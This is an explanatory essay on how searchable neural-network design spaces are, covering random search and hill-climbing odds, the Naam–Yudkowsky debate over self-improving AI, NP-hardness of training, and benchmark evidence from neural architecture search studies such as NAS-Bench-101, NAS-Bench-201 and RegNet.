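# How searchable the space of neural network designs has proven

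## What is searched, and what makes a search easy or hard?

Neural networks are the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Developers improve them by applying more computing power and data to an existing design or by finding a better design. Finding a better design is a search in which someone proposes a change, trains a network with it, measures the result, and keeps or drops the change. The difficulty of this search bears on an old dispute about whether AI systems that do AI research would improve themselves quickly or soon run out of improvements they had the resources to find.

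### Networks, architectures and recipes

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Training sets the weights. Usually, a computer runs the network on examples, calculates a single number for how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss slightly. Together, these directions are called the gradient. A large language model, the kind of network that generates text, has billions of weights or more, and its training repeats this process many thousands of times.

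A network's architecture is its arrangement of operations, including the number and width of its layers, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. It doesn't include the learned weights. A convolutional network, long the standard choice for images, applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies nearly all large language models, alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer calculates how relevant other words are to each word and mixes in information from them based on that relevance. A feed-forward layer then processes the numbers representing each word separately. Transformers also have smaller parts, such as shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output and normalization steps that keep the numbers in a workable range. Every part has variants, and much architecture research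 consists of swapping one for another.

The training recipe is everything about how people train a network apart from its architecture. It includes the data and their order, and the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into weight changes. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change. Low-level code runs the network's arithmetic on chips, and better code can make the network run much faster without changing its outputs. The design space is every combination of architecture, optimizer, training settings and code that a search could try. Even a few choices produce a large space, since thirty independent yes-or-no choices give 2^30 designs, slightly more than a billion.

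### Design as a search

A search needs a set of designs, a score for each design and some budget, because every score costs a training run. The simplest method is random search: draw designs at random and keep the best. No trial informs the next one, so the odds of success depend only on how common good designs are. Suppose a fraction p of all designs counts as good. One random trial misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

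1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 60 this comes to about 95%, so sixty trials will very probably turn up a design from the top 5%. The size of the space does not enter the formula, so sixty draws from a trillion designs do as well as sixty from a thousand. Rarer designs take more trials. For small p, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/p trials, or about three billion for a one-in-a-billion design. The formula also does not measure how much better the top 5% is than the rest. If all designs perform nearly alike, finding one from the top 5% brings little improvement.

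Hill-climbing, or local search, uses the results of earlier trials. It repeatedly changes one part of a design and keeps the change if the result improves. Whether this helps depends on the landscape, meaning the performance of every design together with which designs are one small change apart. With the thirty yes-or-no choices, there are about a billion designs. If each right choice adds something to the score regardless of the other choices, hill-climbing finds the best design in 31 trials, one to score the starting point and one for each choice. If instead a single exact combination works and every other one scores zero, finding it takes about half a billion trials on average, whatever order they are tried in. Both cases have the same number of designs and a single best one. The second is a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which good designs are rare and failed attempts give no hint where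 they lie.

Most real landscapes presumably lie somewhere between the two locks. Similar designs may tend to score alike, which gives hill-climbing something to follow, and the climb may still end at a local optimum: a design that no single small change improves, though a better one exists further away. The more local optima a landscape has, and the worse they are, the more often a climber has to start again elsewhere. (For a few small sets of architectures, researchers have trained every member and can count the local optima directly.)

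Noise makes every landscape harder to search. Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights, so the same design scores slightly differently when the random seed changes. The variation due to seeds alone is called the noise floor, and a difference between two designs that is smaller than this is not meaningful. If a design's scores have standard deviation σ across repeated runs and a rival design is better by d on average, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 8(σ/d)² runs of each design. An improvement half as large as σ therefore takes 32 runs of each, and halving the improvement again quadruples that number. The top scorer in a long list of noisy trials is also usually lucky as well as good, so its score overstates its merit.

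How much any of this matters depends on how much compute each trial takes. A small image classifier can train in minutes, whereas the largest language models occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running sixty trials is easy for the classifier but infeasible for the largest language models. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and rely on transfer, meaning that an improvement still holds in another codebase, task or model size. They also need gains to combine. Ten changes that each cut training compute by a factor of 1.2 cut it by a factor of about 6.2 if the gains multiply, but only by 1.2 if all ten fix the same weakness. Even when the landscape looks smooth in a small test, the search can fail to produce a useful gain if the improvements do not transfer to the large model or do not combine.

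### The objection from complexity

One well-known argument about the difficulty of designing a mind doesn't rely on measuring any landscape. Its premises are that hard problems get disproportionately harder as they grow, and that designing a mind is a hard problem. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used it in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay first published as a guest post in early 2014, to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI redesigns itself over and over in a very short time. He drew an analogy with computational chemistry, where nobody can solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods scale as N², so doubling the size of the problem quadruples the work. If designing intelligence were also an N² problem, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor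 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the series would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

Taking square roots repeatedly reproduces these figures. When difficulty grows with the square, a designer that is g times better than the last one can raise the level by a factor of √g. Starting from 2, the factors are 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on, and their product is 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2. In a follow-up essay, quoted at length in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam reported that a reader had graphed several difficulty curves and that growth levelled off under nearly every one steeper than a straight line. A writer trained in complexity theory made a similar argument on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it follows a curve like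 T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The writer compared machine design with chess, where extra computing power helps less and less, and found it "very plausible" that the same holds for design, but granted that nobody can know for sure.

The weak point is the exponent, which Naam took from chemistry by analogy. In an earlier wording of his essay, which Gwern preserves, the same N² assumption led to a successor only 70% as intelligent as its designer. That figure and 1.41 come from the same square root (1.41 is about 70% of 2), and the difference seems to lie in whether the AI has to design a mind from nothing or can start from the one it already has. This is close to the difference between searching for a rare design without guidance and improving an existing one step by step, and the exponent does not determine which kind of search the AI faces. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity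 is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal of Naam, likened the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows well enough to multiply.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had already put the objection in terms of search before arguing against it. On this view, most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easiest improvements are found first, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that improvement gives log(w + log(w)), and then the process stalls. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.

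Yudkowsky countered this with the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection works by mutation and recombination, without foresight, and it is slow. By his figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and needs about 875 generations to do so. If each further gain in intelligence had become much harder to reach, such a weak process should have stalled. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that human engineers can hold a whole design in mind and reach designs that natural selection almost never does, such as the freely rotating wheel, so the problem should be easier for them at every stage.

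He also answered the chess comparison. Exponentially more computing power does bring only linear gains in playing strength if the program stays the same, but searching through program designs got around those diminishing returns. The 1997 champion machine Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on about a fifth as many.

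The evolutionary argument does show that brains could improve along at least one long path of small changes. It is weaker evidence that following such a path takes little effort, because natural selection ran its trials on whole populations over millions of years. Yudkowsky raised two further difficulties. Selection on hominid brains had almost certainly intensified, so steady progress may have required increasing effort. And we could only have evolved on a planet where such a path existed. The dispute remains open. In 2025 the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, treats an explosion, a mere speed-up and a quick fizzle as all possible, and finds growth towards infinity in finite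 time harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

### What a proof of hardness leaves open

Computer scientists have a precise notion of a hard search, and they have applied it to neural networks. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

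In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that training even a tiny network belongs in this group. Their network has n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The task is to decide whether any weights and thresholds classify a given set of examples without error. The proof treats each example as a corner of an n-dimensional cube, labeled plus or minus, and each hidden node as a plane that cuts the cube, so training means placing two planes that separate the labels.

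Blum and Rivest showed that anyone who could always do this quickly could also quickly solve "set splitting", a problem already known to be NP-complete. The task is to divide a collection of items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. They turned each item into a minus corner next to the origin, and the origin and each listed subset into plus corners. Two planes that confine all the plus points to one quadrant then divide the items into two valid groups, and six extra points rule out every other way of separating the labels. Accepting a rough fit does not make training easy in general, since J. Stephen Judd had shown earlier that, for some networks, getting just two-thirds of the examples right is also NP-complete.

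Engineers nevertheless routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the worst case. For any training method, there are sets of examples on which it does badly as the problem grows, but ordinary data need not resemble those sets. Gwern's reconstruction of the complexity objection lists training deep neural networks among the tasks that are supposed to hold an AI back. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is hard in the same worst-case sense. Yet Gwern notes that programs have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. A problem's worst-case hardness is therefore a poor guide to how well people can solve it in practice.

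The theorem also assumes a fixed network, and Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or input encoding might make the same examples easy. For example, training one variant of their three-node network is NP-complete, but a single node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify everything the variant can, and a standard method trains that node quickly. The activation function also matters. DasGupta (1994) observed that the problem is not NP-hard in general for the smooth activation functions then in practical use, and is trivial for some of them, but is NP-hard again with a piecewise-linear function. DasGupta (1995) added that the problem becomes tractable when the number of inputs stays constant, and took the hardness results as a reason to change a network's architecture during training.

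The success of training removes one reason to be pessimistic about searching for designs, but it gives no reason to expect that search to be easy. Training works because the loss changes smoothly with the weights, so a little computation gives the downhill direction for billions of weights at once. Most design choices have no such gradient. Comparing one optimizer with another, or convolution with attention, takes at least one full training run for each, and the results are noisy. Training also gets easier when engineers add more weights than the task requires, because more settings of the weights then fit the data, but adding options to a design space doesn't necessarily make good designs more common. How common good designs are, and whether small changes lead to them, depend on the design space, and researchers can find out only by training the networks and comparing their scores.

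## Does architecture search beat random search?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the search for architectures within a defined set, and random search is its natural baseline. If good architectures are rare but earlier trials help predict where they are, a method that learns from those trials should beat random search by a wide margin. In several comparisons from 2019, the margin was small, and random search sometimes did better.

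### How architecture search works

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides a NAS system into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the system can express, the search method chooses which to try next, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is.

The modern wave of this research began with Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Their system uses a second neural network, the controller, to generate an architecture as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. The system trains the resulting network for 50 passes through the data (epochs) and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. It then adjusts the controller to make choices that led to high accuracy more likely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the system trained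 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best one had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer by hand. A comparable network designed by hand had an error rate of 3.74%.

Accounts differ on how long the first search took. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same group, gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, about 61 years on a single GPU. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. The follow-up's own search used 500 GPUs for four days. It searched only for a small block of layers, called a cell, and built the full network by stacking copies of it. Each cell had five steps, each of which took two earlier outputs, applied one of 13 operations to each and combined the results. Most later search spaces also consist of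 cells.

Architecture search spends nearly all of its compute training designs that it then discards, so later work concentrated on faster evaluation. Early stopping ends the training of weak designs after a short time. Weight sharing trains a single set of weights once for all designs in the space, then scores each design by switching on only the parts it contains. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, put the evaluation time per CIFAR-10 design at 4 GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing. However, a design's score with shared weights may not reliably predict how well it would perform if trained separately.

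Two weight-sharing methods, ENAS and DARTS, recur in the comparisons. ENAS keeps a controller like Zoph and Le's. DARTS blends all the candidate operations at each point of the cell, adjusts the blend using the gradient, and then keeps the operations with the most weight.

### Random search with a fair budget

Random search was already well regarded for tuning hyperparameters. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued that only a few hyperparameters matter on any one task. With nine trials for two hyperparameters, a grid tries three values of each, whereas random search tries nine. If only one of the two matters, six of the grid's trials repeat a value of it that was already tested. The argument plausibly carries over to architectures. If most choices in a cell make little difference, a random cell has to get only the few important ones right.

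Early NAS papers did not test random search thoroughly. Li and Talwalkar point out that the ENAS paper compared its method with one random architecture, and the DARTS paper used 8 for text and 24 for images. They gave random search about as much computation as DARTS used and combined it with early stopping. They trained every design for one epoch, trained the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this selection up to a maximum of 300 epochs. Random search could then try more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 in 9 GPU-days, and more than 300 in 2 GPU-days on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Text models are scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

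| Method | CIFAR-10 error, average | CIFAR-10 error, best | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | – | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | – | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 2.62% | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.85% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 2.71% | 55.5 |

Random search with early stopping performed about as well as ENAS. Its 2.85% error on CIFAR-10 was the best of ten training runs of the same design, which averaged 3.03%, so its 0.04-point lead over ENAS is not meaningful. DARTS did better than random search on both tasks, and its published average on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 9% fewer errors.

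Random search with weight sharing did better than random search with early stopping on both CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was still slightly higher than that of DARTS, but on Penn Treebank it had the lowest perplexity of any NAS method in the comparison. That result is fragile, because Li and Talwalkar had tuned several of the method's settings to get it, and a second run with new seeds reached a perplexity of only 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six runs averaged 2.92% error. A hand-designed recurrent network with an improved output layer had already reached a perplexity of 54.4 on Penn Treebank, lower than any network found by the searches.

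The published results that random search had to match were hard to check. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers on new NAS methods published at leading conferences since 2018 and found that none was exactly reproducible. Five had released no code, and the rest left out the random seeds. When Li and Talwalkar trained ENAS's published Penn Treebank design with the code supplied, they could not reach its published perplexity of 56.3. The best perplexity they could report for it, using the DARTS team's code, was 58.6, clearly worse than random search achieved.

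### Searched designs against the average one

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which draws several random architectures and returns the one that scores best, from random sampling, which draws one and returns it regardless of its score. A search method that can't beat random sampling has found nothing better than the average random design.

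Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used this lower bar for eight methods on five sets of images. They drew eight random designs from each method's own search space, ran the method eight times, and trained all the designs with that method's own recipe. The space and the recipe were then the same on both sides, and any difference came from the search. They expressed it as a relative improvement,

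RI = 100 × (A_search − A_random) / A_random

where each A is an average accuracy. Of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, 27 came out above zero and 13 below. The largest gain was 2.87% and the largest loss 3.44%, both on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the average design on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the developers had tuned their methods, the results ran from −0.48% to 0.74%.

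To see why the differences were so small, Yang and colleagues drew 214 random designs from the DARTS space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. They averaged 97.03% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst reached 96.18% and the best 97.56%. A perfect search of this sample would therefore have gained about half a point over the average. (Half a point is more than it sounds at this level, since it removes nearly a fifth of the remaining errors, but some of it is luck.)

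Yang and colleagues also trained 32 random designs twice with different seeds, which gives an estimate of how much of the difference between designs is luck. A design's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most. The two rankings had a Kendall tau of 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, so about one pair of designs in four changed places. If seed effects follow a bell curve, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, half the spread among the 214 designs. Telling apart two designs that differ by 0.1 points would then take around 11 training runs of each, which few searches would have the compute to do.

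The training recipe mattered much more than the choice of design. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs from the DARTS space in ten ways, from a plain recipe to one with several refinements, such as masking out parts of the pictures and training for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. Accuracy differed by over 3 points between the plainest and fullest recipes, though the fullest also widened the networks, so the difference was not purely due to training. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. Papers that introduced a new search method together with a better recipe could easily credit the search with gains that came from the recipe.

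Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* and traced part of it to weight sharing. On Penn Treebank, random designs averaged a perplexity of 60.13, compared with 59.88 for ENAS, 60.61 for DARTS and 61.99 for NAO, a method that learns to predict performance. The best single design in the experiment was random. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random average by less than half a point, though the leads of ENAS and NAO were statistically significant.

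Yu and colleagues then shrank the Penn Treebank space to 32 designs and trained each one ten times to establish their true ranking, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. None of the three search methods found the best design in any of ten runs, and ENAS returned the same design each time. Ranking the 32 designs by their scores with shared weights gave a Kendall tau of −0.004 with the true ranking, which means almost no correlation. In a larger space of convolutional networks, the figure was 0.195. A method guided by such scores can hardly do better than chance, even in a space where accurate scores would make good designs easy to find, so part of the disappointing record of NAS is due to inaccurate scoring.

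### Experts built the search spaces

Random search also does well partly because the search spaces were built by people who knew which networks worked. This is the main objection to reading much into its success. Zoph and colleagues chose their 13 operations because they were common in the literature on convolutional networks, and they modelled their cell on repeated blocks in successful hand-designed networks. They themselves concluded that their space was "well-constructed such that random search can perform reasonably well".

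In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) made the same point about the rules for wiring a cell. In the NASNet space, which Zoph and colleagues introduced in 2017, every cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it, and every step inside it takes exactly two inputs. Such rules exclude most possible wirings before the search begins. On this view, the experts had already done much of the searching when they wrote the rules, which would explain why the search method made so little difference.

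Xie and colleagues tested how far the wiring could depart from those rules. They used three methods of generating random graphs and turned each graph into a network by putting the same operation at every node. The Watts–Strogatz method places the nodes in a ring, joins each to its neighbors and then redirects some of the links at random. They trained five networks from each setting and reported the average rather than the best result. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, the Watts–Strogatz networks averaged 79.0% accuracy. ResNet-50, a hand-designed network that needs about the same computation, reached 77.1%. The random networks were trained with extra safeguards against overfitting, so the wiring may not account for the whole difference.

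Among smaller networks, the random ones averaged 74.7% accuracy, higher than the designs from DARTS (73.1%) and the best small NASNet (74.0%). AmoebaNet-C, a design found by evolutionary search, reached 75.7%.

The generating rule mattered much more than the individual network drawn from it. Among the small networks, mean accuracy ranged from 70.7% to 73.8% across settings, while networks from the same setting typically had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for retraining a single ResNet-50. Picking the best of several draws would have gained little, so Xie and colleagues didn't do it. They argued that human effort had moved from designing networks to designing the rules that generate them.

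It is unclear which part of the experts' knowledge matters most. Yang and colleagues replaced the operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately poor selection, including large and wasteful convolutions, and trained 56 random designs from the modified space. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed cell structure probably accounts for most of the quality. Xie and colleagues' networks performed well without that structure, but they kept other standard features, such as convolutions, normalization and stages of shrinking resolution.

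In the random-search formula, the fraction p of good designs is high inside these spaces, so a few dozen draws are enough. Decades of work on image networks had produced regions where nearly every design works reasonably well, which would not exist if good designs were isolated. Good designs may still be rare among all possible networks, and searches that start from basic mathematical operations face a much harder test. Some recent systems also use AI to build the search space. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses a planner to propose 10 to 20 slots with 4 to 8 alternatives each, giving between a million and 10^18 combinations, and then runs an evolutionary search with at most 160 evaluations.

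### Where search did help

Search methods have beaten random search in several direct comparisons. In Zoph and Le's 2016 comparison on Penn Treebank, the controller's best design and the average of its top designs both beat their random-search counterparts. In the 2017 follow-up, the best design from reinforcement learning beat the best random one by over a percentage point on CIFAR-10, although Zoph and colleagues noted that the gap had narrowed since the first paper. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) shows a modest lead for evolutionary search, which keeps a population of designs and makes small random changes to the better ones. In one search space, it reached 79.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.0% for random search, each after 300 GPU-days.

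NAS-Bench-101, a published table of results for about 423,000 small convolutional designs, made a cleaner test possible because a search can look up a design's true score instead of training it. Its designs are also less uniformly good than those in the DARTS space. Their accuracy averages 90.93%, with a standard deviation of 5.84 points, and the best reaches 95.06%. With weight sharing, the best design that ENAS found in ten runs ranked about 97,000th, and NAO's ranked about 19,500th. When Yu and colleagues let both methods learn from the true scores, ENAS's best design rose to 4,610th and NAO's to 3,543rd, with accuracies just above 94%.

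With accurate scores, the reported probability of beating random search rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. These probabilities match a comparison with only ten random designs, one for each run. NAO's best design lies in the top 0.84% of the space, and (1 − 0.0084)^10 is 0.92. A random search that looked up about 360 designs would have a 95% chance of finding one at least as good. The probabilities also leave out the scores that the methods look up while they learn. The experiment therefore shows that accurate scores help these methods a great deal, but not that the methods beat random search with the same number of lookups. *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that hill-climbing, a far simpler method, also does "surprisingly well" on such benchmarks.

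Search is more clearly useful when a design has to be fast or small as well as accurate. An operation's speed depends on the chip, so an architecture that is fast on one chip may be slow on another, and experts have less experience to draw on when they design the search space. EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers from 2019, came from a search that weighed accuracy against computation. Jet-Nemotron, a family of language models from 2025, came from a search for more efficient attention layers in an existing model.

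Showing that a search method beats random sampling requires comparing the two on the same space. *S3NAS* (2020) made this comparison for networks that had to run within a time limit on a specialized AI chip. Both of its random baselines were "quite competitive" with other published networks, but noticeably less accurate than the designs its search found.

Such leads also don't necessarily last. The smallest NASNet reached 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet, 3.1 points above the hand-designed mobile networks of its day. By the time Xie and colleagues made their comparison two years later, the hand-designed MobileNet v2 and ShuffleNet v2 had reached 74.7% and 74.9% with about the same amount of computation.

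## Can small changes lead to the best design?

In the spaces that experts have built, a few dozen random draws usually turn up a good design. The best one is harder to find, since there may be only one among thousands. Hill-climbing can find it with little compute if small improvements tend to lead towards it, and researchers can check this in spaces where they have trained every design.

### Benchmarks that record every design

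Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) published the first such record, *NAS-Bench-101*. It is the table of scores that Yu and colleagues used to test ENAS and NAO. Its cells are graphs with at most seven nodes and nine connections. Two nodes are the input and the output, and each of the others applies one of three common image operations. Ying and colleagues trained each of the roughly 423,000 designs on CIFAR-10 at four training lengths, three times per length with different random seeds. The runs, about five million in total, took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

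Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, also trained every design in a smaller space, using a single recipe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of ImageNet pictures shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Each cell has four nodes and six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, including one that passes its input on unchanged and one that blocks it. That makes 5^6 = 15,625 designs. If a small change means swapping one operation for another, every design has 6 × 4 = 24 neighbors, and no two designs are more than six changes apart.

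### Climbing from every starting point

White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, used these records to test the simplest form of hill-climbing:

1. Pick a design at random and train it.
2. Train all of its neighbors.
3. If the best neighbor scores better than the current design, move to it and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, because the current design is a local optimum.

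They ran this procedure on NAS-Bench-201 from all 15,625 starting points, using three versions of the CIFAR-10 scores. The standard version uses one of each design's three recorded runs, chosen at random, so it has the normal amount of noise. The second averages the three runs, which should divide the random error by √3, a reduction of about 40%. In the third, White and colleagues replaced every score with a random number, so that a design's score was unrelated to its neighbors' scores. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many designs a climber must train to find the best one.

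| Scores | Average steps | Local optima | Starts that reach the best design | Estimated trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise reduced | 5.36 | 21 | 47.4% | 270 |
| Normal noise | 4.97 | 55 | 6.71% | 1,800 |
| Random numbers | 2.56 | 616 | 0.717% | 8,600 |

The estimated number of trainings per success is the number of steps times 24, divided by the success rate, since a climb that gets stuck has to be restarted. With reduced noise, for example, a climb takes 5.36 × 24 ≈ 129 trainings and succeeds 47.4% of the time, so a success takes 129 / 0.474 ≈ 270 trainings on average. Sampling designs blindly without repeats would take about 7,800 trainings on average, half the space. Blind sampling therefore needs roughly 29 times as many trainings as hill-climbing with reduced noise and four times as many with normal noise. Hill-climbing has no advantage when the scores are random.

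These figures are rough and somewhat too high, because they ignore repeated designs and a climber that has just moved has already trained four of its 24 new neighbors. Each averaged score takes three training runs, so the search with reduced noise needs about 810 runs. That is still less than half the number needed with normal noise, so training every design three times would reduce the total here. Noise adds so many runs because a lucky result can make a mediocre design look better than all its neighbors, and the climber then stops there. Some of the 21 remaining local optima may also result from noise, since averaging three runs doesn't remove all of it.

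Most engineers also aren't trying to find the single best design, and a search that makes small changes and stops at a good local optimum may lose very little accuracy. In Dong and Yang's tests, the best design classified 91.61% of CIFAR-10's validation images correctly, compared with an average of 90.93% for the designs that random search found and 90.83% for a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, the best design reached 73.49%, about 2.5 points above random search.

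Even where small changes can lead to the best design, a search method can fail if it misjudges how good the designs are. On NAS-Bench-201, DARTS ended with a cell that only passes its inputs along and has a test accuracy of 54.30% on CIFAR-10. Dong and Yang suggest that this may have happened because DARTS used settings its developers chose for another search space.

### Why climbing works

White and colleagues explain these results by the correlation between neighbors' scores. A design is a local optimum only if all 24 of its neighbors are worse. Let q be the chance that any one neighbor is worse, given the design's own score. If the neighbors' scores are otherwise independent, the chance that all 24 are worse is q^24, and

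expected number of local optima = 15,625 × average of q^24

If scores were random, a design would be as likely as any of its 24 neighbors to be the best of the group. On average, 1 in 25 designs would then be a local optimum, or 625 in total, close to the 616 in the experiment.

Correlation between neighbors' scores lowers q, the chance that a neighbor is worse, for good designs. If scores are random, a design better than 95% of the space has a q of 0.95, and its chance of being stuck is 0.95^24, or about 29%. If scores are correlated, most neighbors of a good design are also good. If a quarter of them are better still, the chance of being stuck falls to 0.75^24, or about one in a thousand. Most good designs therefore have a better neighbor, and the search can keep improving until its score is near the best in the space.

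White and colleagues measured the correlation by taking a walk of 100,000 random changes through the space and comparing the scores along the way. Designs a change or two apart had similar scores, but the similarity disappeared beyond a distance of about 3.5. With estimates of these correlations, their formulas predicted fairly accurately how often a climb would end close to the best score.

Ying and colleagues had found the same pattern in NAS-Bench-101, where a small change means replacing an operation or adding or removing a connection. Scores there were correlated up to a distance of about six changes. Only 11 other designs were statistically indistinguishable from the best one, and a random draw from all the ways of writing down a cell would hit one of these 12 designs about once in 50,000 tries. However, 35.4% of the space lay within six changes of one of them. A design can thus be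 very rare and still have a large region around it where scores give some indication of the way. (Being within six changes doesn't guarantee that a climb will arrive, since correlation is an average over many designs.)

Simple rules about single changes are less dependable. Replacing a 3×3 convolution with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, lowered accuracy by 1.99 points on average. Yet some of the best cells in NAS-Bench-101 contain max-pooling, so an operation's value depends on the rest of the cell. Hill climbing can still work because it tests each change in the current design.

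White and colleagues also compared hill-climbing with random search, evolutionary search and two methods that use earlier results to predict which designs are promising. Each method could look up 300 scores. With reduced noise, hill-climbing did best both on NAS-Bench-101 and in the DARTS space, which has about 10^18 designs. With normal noise, it did about as well as one of the prediction methods. On the shrunken ImageNet pictures, however, every method did worse with scores averaged to reduce noise.

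The result for the DARTS space is weaker evidence than the others. Nobody can train 10^18 networks, so the benchmark predicts each design's score using a statistical model fitted to a sample of trained designs. Such a model may well smooth over irregularities in the real scores, making the space look easier to search through small changes. Random designs in that space also differ little in accuracy, so there is not much to gain from searching.

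### Improving the rules instead of the design

In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues took small steps of another kind by changing the rules that define a space. They kept a change if typical designs got better, or got simpler without getting worse. Their initial space, AnyNet, contains convolutional networks with four stages. Each stage has four settings: the number of blocks (groups of layers), their width, and two settings for the convolutions inside them. The 16 settings allow about 1.8 × 10^18 designs.

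In each round, they drew 500 random designs of similar computational cost and trained each on ImageNet for ten epochs. For every error level e, they then calculated

F(e) = (number of designs with error below e) / 500

This curve describes the whole population, so one lucky run hardly affects it. The researchers looked for patterns among the better designs, made one into a rule, drew 500 new designs that fit the rule, and compared their curve with the previous one. Because the networks were small and the training runs short, a round took about as much computation as five full training runs of ResNet-50.

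| Rule added | Effect on the error curve | Designs left |
|---|---|---|
| None (AnyNet) | – | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| Same narrowing inside the blocks of every stage | Almost none | 6.8 × 10^16 |
| Same grouping of channels in every stage | Almost none | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Width never shrinks from one stage to the next | Much better | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| Number of blocks never shrinks from one stage to the next | Better | 5.5 × 10^11 |
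| Widths follow a rounded straight line (RegNet) | Better average than AnyNet, best designs kept | 3.0 × 10^8 |

The last rule came from a plot of the 20 best designs, in which block width grew roughly linearly with block number j, as w₀ + w_a × j. The rule rounds these widths to a few levels so that all blocks in a stage share a width. The resulting space, RegNet, has six settings. Radosavovic and colleagues found that about 32 random draws from it are likely to yield a good model. If "likely" means a 95% chance, roughly one RegNet design in eleven is good.

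RegNet's design rules excluded all but about one in six billion of the original designs without losing the best performance. A few simple rules could hardly have done this if good designs were scattered at random. The rules also held outside the conditions that produced them. RegNet still had a better error curve than AnyNet when the networks were larger, trained for longer, given a fifth stage or built from other types of block.

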